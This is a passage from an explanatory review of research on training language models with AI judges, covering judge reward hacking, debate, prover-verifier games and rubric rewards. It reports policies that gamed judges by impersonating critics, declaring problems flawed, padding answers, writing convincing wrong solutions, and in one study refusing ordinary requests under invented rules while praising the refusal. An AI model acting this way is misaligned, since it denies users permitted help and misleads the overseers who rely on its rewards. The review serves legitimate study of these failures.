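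Fixing a single weakness delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had won before, and a different one took hold 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, that exploit was later replaced by one that the judge accepted more often.

The planting limits what the study can show about ordinary training. Without it, the policy wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, and no run was hacked within 300 steps. A designer also has to list the exploits in advance, which is hard when the problem is fluent mistakes. But the same calculation works for wrong answers as a whole. Before training, 79.1% of the answers from Zhou's policy were wrong and the judge accepted 65.1% of those, so mistakes earned a reward in about 51% of attempts. Zhou multiplies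 these two rates to get a warning score, which correctly ranked his experiments by the severity of the inflation. Estimating the score takes a modest set of problems with known answers.

### Do judges that reason hold up better?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied open-ended requests, which have no single answer that could be written down in advance. They used the scores of a large model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller Qwen judges to predict them on a scale from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score at once, and others reasoned in writing first. They then trained policies using the small judges' scores and had the large model score the results.

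Policies fooled every judge that didn't reason. The small judge's scores for them climbed towards 9, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. Using a larger judge delayed this but didn't prevent it. Giving a judge a rubric didn't prevent it either. With reasoning judges, the large model's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that this apparent success came from a trick the Llama policy had learned. In all of the more than 100 responses they inspected, it declined an ordinary request, invented a rule that prohibited the request, and then praised its own refusal. The large model gave these responses high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of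 Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

Reasoning judges therefore matched the standard better, but the standard could be fooled. Their advantage seems to have come from learning from the large model's written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without it failed like the others, and judges that had learned to reason only briefly did worse than those that reasoned at length. A judge that learns to copy another model's reasoning may well copy its weaknesses too, which would explain why the policy's trick worked on both.

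Ordinary accuracy tests would not have predicted this. On a fixed set of responses, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 for agreement with the large model, where 100 is perfect. A 4-billion-parameter judge that did reason scored 85.9, yet only the policies trained with the 14-billion judge ended up with low scores from the large model. Wang found that accuracy did predict the severity of hacking, but he measured it on answers from the policy that was about to train, whereas Liu and colleagues used responses from a mixture of other models. Reasoning judges also take a lot of compute, and in these experiments the judge needed as many machines as the policy.

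### Right answers that the judge rejects

Designers who worry about false positives usually make the judge stricter, which creates a different problem. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or write "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only if the judge was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

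Before training, a Llama model knew the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Twelve of its right answers to the 750 training questions were about former states, and a strict judge rejected 11 of them. After training, the model refused to name 98% of those 187 capitals, though none of the questions about them had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it answered about 95% of the refused questions correctly.

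Accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the loss, because equally strict random rejection produced similar figures. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges rejected the same answers. Yue and Vance recommend checking which kinds of correct answers the judge rejects before training, and breaking down refusals by kind afterwards.

False positives behaved differently here. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question. The difference in tasks may explain the apparent conflict with Zhou's results. A convincing way to write up a calculation can earn a reward on almost any maths problem, but memorising the wrong capital for one country doesn't help with questions about another. Yue and Vance also found that a judge's bias towards a certain form of answer, such as long answers, did carry over to new questions.

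They then replaced the judge with the model's own votes. Before training, the model answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer became the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, this did about as well as training on the true answers, and the models refused only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals whose answers they had known. R-Zero also set its answer keys by vote, and they got worse over time, but its solver kept voting on new and harder questions as it changed. Here the model cast all its votes before training, and it could learn to abstain on questions where they were split.

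The vote fails when a model is confidently wrong. In one of the six combinations, answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of the 32 votes agreed, so a threshold of 20 rewarded many wrong answers. Raising the threshold to 27 fixed the problem, but finding the right threshold requires a sample of questions with known answers.

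## Can an adversary make a weak judge's verdict reliable?

A judge that accepts a convincing mistake might reject it if someone pointed it out. *Debate* is a training game built on this idea. One model answers a question, a second model argues against the answer, and a judge decides between them. The second model earns a reward when the judge sides with it, which creates an incentive to look for errors that the judge would miss, but also to invent errors.

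### Narrowing a dispute to one small claim

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two models take turns making short statements, and a person then picks the one that said the most true and useful things. The models train by self-play. Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would let people supervise models that know far more than the people do, because the debaters narrow the question down to something the judge can check, and the judge never has to settle the whole question.

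In their example of counting prime numbers, one model, Alice, says that 7 of the whole numbers from 0 to 15 are prime. The right count is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The other model, Bob, knows this, but the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half to dispute.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
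|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

In each round, Alice's counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts is false too. After four rounds Alice is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. For the numbers up to about a million, the game takes only 20 rounds. If Alice had given the true count of 6 at the start, Bob would have had no way to win.

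Most arguments don't divide this neatly, but Irving and colleagues expect them to narrow in a similar way. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether Bob is right about the express service. A debater loses if it abandons its line of argument and suggests Hawaii instead, because otherwise the dispute would never narrow.

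The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They support it with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Imagine that the judge is a program, H, that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If one model supplies a solution for H to check, H can answer those in NP, a class that includes large Sudoku puzzles. With two models, Alice wins on the question q if:

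there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

Here x is Alice's statement and y is Bob's reply, and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play with a suitable H gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

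The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never errs on the small claim at the end. In practice, the method also requires that training get close to perfect play and that the judge be able to trust the debaters' evidence. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and worry that people may reject a true statement because it conflicts with their existing beliefs.

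Their main experiment avoided the problem of false evidence. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that saw nothing else. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and neither could lie about a pixel. The judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. About half of this gain came from making the liar name its false digit in advance. Without that requirement, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

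### Errors that neither debater can find

Bob won the prime game because he knew which half was wrong in every round. Suppose he knows only that the total is wrong and has to guess which half to dispute. If only one half contains an error each round, his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Once he disputes a half that Alice counted correctly, she can defend it honestly and win.

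In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found something similar in real arguments. They tested debate with people as debaters and judges, and changed the rules to fix several problems. But a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no fix for it. The judge can't reject every argument that is too long to check, because some true conclusions need long arguments.

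Later theoretical work has reduced the computation required of the honest debater. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the original framework expected the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and it gives new rules under which a polynomial number is enough. But even a polynomial number can be too many. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that a version of the reasoning that people could judge may be far too long to write out, even when a version an AI could judge is short. The natural solution is to break the problem into smaller ones and follow only one path through them, but that brings back the errors that neither debater can find.

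According to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the dishonest strategy in a debate takes little computation, while the honest debater has to solve a much harder problem to beat it. *Prover-estimator debate* is meant to reduce this imbalance. One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each of those is to be true, so the honest side no longer has to say exactly where the error is. The guarantee holds only if small changes in these estimates don't change the final answer, and it isn't clear how many real arguments meet that condition. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built a version with language models and reinforcement learning, and they describe misaligned incentives in practice even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

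### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Until recently, few experiments had tested whether trained models run into these problems. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain on reading comprehension, but the researchers chose which of two answers each debater had to defend. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, is closer to how a developer would use the method. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training with a model as the judge.

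In this study, a solver writes a solution to a competition-style maths problem, and a critic writes a short critique of it. The judge reads both and gives eight independent verdicts on whether the solver's final answer is right. The solver's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six verdicts favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

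A single policy, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles. The judge is a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It can solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the policy can at the start, but the policy soon overtakes it. The researchers used stored answers to measure accuracy, but neither the critic nor the judge saw them.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy with the judge but no critic, and with an answer key instead of the judge. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

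| What decides the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

Replacing the answer key with a judge cost 4.67 points, and adding a critic won back 2.11 of them:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The percentage represents only 2 points, and it is uncertain because only one run used the answer key. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the critic's share would have been 37% or 57%.

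The larger difference came after the peak, when accuracy without a critic fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The solver had learned to add remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

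With a critic, the solver didn't develop the same tricks, and its accuracy levelled off near the peak. This matters more to a developer than the extra 2 points, because someone without an answer key can't see where the peak is and will probably train past it.

Part of this stability may reflect slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (the step size α in the update formula) by three quarters and trained the solver on only about half of each batch. Either change could delay hacking. However, when they played earlier and later versions of the solver and critic against each other, both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy held up long after that.

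Simpler remedies did not work. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the solver hacked it even faster. Asking the solver to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In early tests, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that both have to train. They also cite a conflicting study by Gould and colleagues (2026), in which critiques improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. Gould and colleagues imitated training by choosing the best of many outputs, which may not bring out the tricks that a critic has to learn to counter.

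An experiment using a fifth of the training problems suggests why hacking is hard to prevent. When trained with an answer key, the policy overfitted, doing much better on its training problems than on new ones, but this gap in reward was smaller when it was trained with a judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick for fooling the judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical skill works only on some. If so, a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect the policy's behaviour on all the others.

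### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques got longer, the judge tended to favour long ones, and the critic was soon winning on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, probably because a solver that loses nearly every verdict has little to learn from.

Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, kept the game balanced. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, a critic will by default learn to exploit the judge. But a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain, so the limits may suppress some of the most useful critiques.

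Even short critiques could mislead. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose whenever the judge rejected one, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It found genuine gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The team's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describes how the critic filled critiques with bold text and capitals and demanded a verdict against the solver.

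The team finds this acceptable because a developer would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The blog post compares the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts are. We find this only partly reassuring because the same policy plays both roles, and discarding the critic's text doesn't remove what the model learned by writing it. Some models that learned to cheat on programming tests also behaved worse in unrelated situations, and learning to bluff a judge might have a similar effect. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate on deception to future work. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce this risk but take twice the memory.

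The researchers also tried telling the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training on the rewards led it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, both with and without a critic. This is a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct than one that had only been told to give wrong answers.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether more debate could make up for a worse judge. They stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could seldom solve a problem by itself. Weakening the judge sped up hacking, but a critic slowed the judge's decline, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both the critic and the reply, accuracy nearly matched what the normal judge achieved with only a critic. Adding the reply made no difference for the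 normal judge.

In the debates behind this result, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work, and the solver replied with accusations and text in capital letters. Yet the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal. One possible explanation is that the judge has less reason to trust either side when both exaggerate in opposite directions.

The judge also limits how much even an honest critic can achieve. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the stored answers to reward the critic. The critic learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well, but when it had to get the judge to reach the right verdict, its reward rose slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely.

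### Why other experiments reached different results

Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, also trained a solver and a critic on maths problems with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but so did the judge's error rate. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, the critic agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

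Accuracy can rise even while a judge deteriorates in this way. Suppose the judge ends up accepting only 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. J, the measure from Rad and colleagues, is then 0.08. Because J is still positive, training moves in the right direction, but slowly.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to problem difficulty. Wells and colleagues' policy could already solve most of the problems, so they restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. We suspect their critic's freedom mattered at least as much, because it always spoke last and could write several times as much as DeepMind's limit allowed. DeepMind's critic also dominated the game when it had no word limit, so the two studies agree more than their headline results suggest.

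*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judging without training, so the critics had no chance to learn what fools a judge. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its answer. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right, with or without a critic that was free to agree or disagree. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers.

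| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance, and the first gain fell to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that benefited, the false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points and the false-negative rate hardly changed.

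In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can work through that input itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. No pair had one of these conditions without the other, so the five pairs can't show which matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) later added a test on maths and described the dividing line as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

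Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these tests, although they helped DeepMind's weakened judge. Training could explain the difference, because a critic that was never rewarded for misleading a judge probably invents fewer quotations, which leaves the solver with less to rebut.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reported on debates about little-known developments in science and technology. For each debate, the researchers assigned a true statement to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and a false statement to another. Each copy defended its statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

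With debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single model arguing for one side, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore seems to have helped, but more than half of the rise only brought the group up to the 50% expected from guessing. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time has a J of about 0.15 if they err equally often in both directions, so the judge's verdicts are a very noisy reward.

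Carro and colleagues also raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, without changing the judges, by combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones. In a larger pool, the 28% of judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. Designers who used only those judges' verdicts would have to pay for more than three times as many verdicts as they kept.

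Model judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The two larger judges already answered most questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could correct few of their verdicts, but a skilled argument for the false statement could overturn many correct ones.

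The design guaranteed that every debate contained such an argument. Irving and colleagues had wanted debaters to choose what to defend, even if both chose the same answer, so that no model was rewarded for defending a position it knew was false. DeepMind's solver and the solvers in Elasky and colleagues' tests wrote their own answers. The critics in those setups could still make false objections, but when an answer was right, they had to find fault with correct work. A debater defending a false statement can instead tell a coherent story of its own.

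The subject probably made a difference too. One of the debates by Carro and colleagues was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. A judge with no sources can't narrow that dispute to a step it can check, so it has to decide which debater sounds more believable. In a maths problem, it can redo the disputed calculation. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that critics help when judges check the critics' claims. It also suggests that good results on maths overstate how much debate would help with advice or research plans, where there is often no small claim to check.

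In some experiments, Carro and colleagues told the model judges to hold a general belief about the topic, and that belief was false half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 52.3% before the debate and 50.8% after it. We give this result little weight, because the model may have kept its assigned belief just to follow its instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% under the same conditions.

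### Teaching the judge with deliberate mistakes

The judge stayed the same in all these experiments. A *prover-verifier game* instead uses an adversary to train the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a small judge, the verifier, to score solutions to grade-school maths problems. The policy, called the prover, was a much larger model that was randomly assigned a helpful or sneaky role for each problem. In both roles it tried to write a solution that the verifier would score highly, but the helpful prover aimed for a correct solution and the sneaky prover for a wrong one.

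Each round begins with a fresh verifier. It learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using stored answers and solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, so it sees the tricks that beat its predecessors. The prover then trains against it. Let v be the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for that problem and role. The prover's reward is:

| Verifier's score | Solution fits the role | Solution doesn't fit the role |
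|---|---|---|
| Above average | v | −v |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover is meant to write right solutions and the sneaky prover wrong ones. If a wrong solution scores 0.6 above average, the sneaky prover earns 0.6 for writing it, and the helpful prover loses 0.6.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that counted the verifier's score only if the solution's correctness matched the role, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the sneaky style without learning to find errors.

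Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool verifiers that had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of its training compute. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

The researchers wanted solutions that people could check, so they gave people 45 seconds to judge each one. People judged solutions from a prover trained only to get right answers less accurately and more slowly than those from the untrained model. Late in that training, many of the prover's solutions were nearly unintelligible even when the answer was right. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, people judged them about as well as the untrained model's solutions, and the helpful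 prover got many more answers right than the untrained model did. Training the helpful prover to write for a small model therefore made its solutions clearer to people too, though no person took part in the training.

In a pilot study, the sneaky prover's solutions also became harder for people to judge, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design flaws. Training this way produces a single model that can write either clear explanations or convincing falsehoods, depending on its instructions.

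Training the prover to write clear solutions lowered its accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' prover at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. One possible cause is the reward table, which gives a right solution −1 if the verifier scores it as less convincing than average. The prover therefore has an incentive to avoid methods that work but that a small model can't follow.

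The game also needs an answer key to train the verifier and reward the prover, so it can't supply verdicts where no key exists. Its advantage over an ordinary answer matcher is that it rewards solutions someone can check. The trained verifier might be useful on problems without stored answers, but Kirchner and colleagues tested it on only one type of problem.

They suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver only for right answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution for a small verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue convincingly for a wrong one in its sneaky role.

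| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The 22.3% may make the ordinary game look worse than it is, because the prover in that version had to write its explanation without reasoning first. Kim and Lee say this could also have contributed to the tax.

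They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their examples gives some reason to doubt it. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the faithful translator's version was wordy but showed every step, including 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, its version still showed the steps for 42 and 126 but gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and gave the answer as 126. A reader would have to do the missing addition to tell which answer was right.

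## Can a scoring rubric replace a win condition?

A question about a sick baby has no stored answer to match, and a debate about the right reply may never reach a small claim that a judge can check. A *rubric* breaks the judgement into a list of weighted criteria for one request, and a language model judge marks each as met or unmet. Rubrics make a reward easier to inspect, but a policy can earn most of the points and still give bad advice.

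### From criteria to a score

Each criterion has a weight, w, which is positive for something a good answer does and negative for something it avoids. Let v be 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, combines the marks like this:

reward = (sum of w × v over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

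Suppose a parent asks what to do about an eight-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5 °C, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby immediately | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | +3 | No | 0 |
| Lists signs of dehydration | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | No | 0 |

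The answer scores 13/16, or 0.81. If it had also recommended aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, it would have scored 5/16, or 0.31. PRBench, a similar set of legal and financial questions, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, which would turn 0.81 into 0.88. The rescaling doesn't affect a training method that divides by the spread of rewards in a group, because the relative distances between attempts stay the same.

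Suppose another answer begins with 2,000 characters about thermometers, fluids and dehydration, and mentions the doctor only in its last line. It meets every positive criterion and scores 1, but a worried parent may stop reading before that line, which is the most important one. The answer could also give a wrong dose of paracetamol and still score 1, because no criterion covers doses.

Adding up points also means that a serious omission may barely lower the score when the rubric is long. With 30 equally weighted criteria, an answer that never mentions the doctor loses only a thirtieth of the points, and can make up the loss with a reminder about fluids.

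### Higher scores, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this happening in training. It describes training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with an ordinary weighted sum, then scoring it on two measures. *Coverage* is the HealthBench score under each conversation's own rubric. *Appropriateness* uses separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

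A language model gave both scores, so the fall might reflect its preferences. But when two models compared answers without a rubric, one chose the untrained model's answers 66% of the time and the other 94%.

The incentive was visible before training began. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation subtracted only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed the reward. A policy could therefore raise its reward by dropping the advice and inserting a medical term.

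Cutting the length of answers by 42% did not change their appropriateness, so length was not the main cause. Changing how the points add up helped more. The study's method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as those about ruling out an emergency. A group earns its points only if the answer meets all of its criteria, so meeting just the easy ones earns nothing. Suppose a group has three criteria, and answers meet each of the first two half the time, independently. Meeting the third then earns, on average, only a quarter of the group's points. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points.

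ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, both higher than with the ordinary rubric. But appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, which the study attributes to cautious answers that leave a lot out. A developer who cared mainly about getting the urgent decision right would still have done better to skip this training.

The harm also depended on the subject. Both judges almost always preferred the trained model in writing and preferred it more than half the time in dialogue, but they disagreed in science. Medical advice may be unusually vulnerable because one decision often matters more than everything else in the answer.

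*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed points with a statistical model from exam marking. The model estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones, then uses the pattern of marks to estimate an answer's overall quality. Training with this method raised the average score by 1.7 points over standard training, though that score was also based on criteria.

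### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A policy can exploit a judge that misreads the criteria, or criteria that leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To measure the judge's errors, they took the criteria it had newly started to mark as met and counted how many of those marks a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

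With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel rejected 39% of the new marks early in medical training and 65% by the end. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it rejected between 15% and 21% throughout. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things an answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. *MetaRubric* (2026) found "vacuous credit", meaning points for information entirely absent from the answer, throughout training.

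Training with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, did not fix the gaps. Strong judges still preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Most of its gains came on criteria that reward an answer for including something, which a model can satisfy by including more of everything.

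Some remedies target the judge and others the rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check any criterion that a fixed rule can settle, which leaves the judge fewer chances to err. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) also scores the precision of what the answer contains, so the policy is not rewarded for coverage alone. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so the list varies during training. This reduced hacking at three model sizes with no measurable loss on the subjects in training.

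Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. In each run, this measure tracked the panel's score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, both the measure and the panel's score stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward kept rising.

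### How much does a good judge cost?

The judge marks every criterion for every attempt, so its price matters. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) asked whether an expensive judge is worth the money. They screened 52 models and chose 12 as training judges. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and only the 8-billion-parameter model on PRBench. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the results.

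Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google. At those rates, grading the 96,000 attempts in a typical run would cost about $12,800 with Claude or $43 with Gemma. Claude used only about four times as many tokens, so most of the difference came from the price per token.

With Gemma 4 26B as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter trainee achieved on average 95% of the available gain, which is the difference between the untrained model's score and its score after training with the best judge tested. The table shows results on HealthBench's hard questions. Agreement is an F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's "met" marks that the reference judges confirm with the share of the reference judges' "met" marks that the judge also gives. A perfect score is 1.

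| Judge in training | Agreement | 8B trainee | 4B trainee | 1.7B trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The last two judges show that a judge can be cheap to run and still train models badly. With LFM2 24B as judge, the largest trainee still improved, but the smallest collapsed, with its average answer shrinking from 808 tokens to about one. Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges as well as Gemma 4 26B did, yet every model trained with it scored lower after training than before. The 8-billion-parameter trainee was grading itself, but the two smaller trainees also got worse, so self-grading can't be the whole explanation. Plesner and colleagues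 leave the cause open.

The 95% is also a generous estimate, because Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well it had worked. They also didn't repeat the runs with controlled random seeds. Their other recommended rule, to take the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, captured 82% of the gain on average but only 46% on HealthBench's mixed questions. They didn't train a model with the three expensive judges because of the cost, so nobody knows whether those judges would have produced a better model. All four researchers work at Handshake AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and so may benefit if rubric training catches on.

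The study didn't test for reward hacking either. On PRBench, the average answer grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit. Its HealthBench scores measure coverage, which rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* while the advice got worse. The results are good evidence that training with a cheap judge can get a model to satisfy a rubric, but they don't show that the model's answers improve in ways the rubric doesn't measure.

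### Why agreement is a poor guide to usefulness

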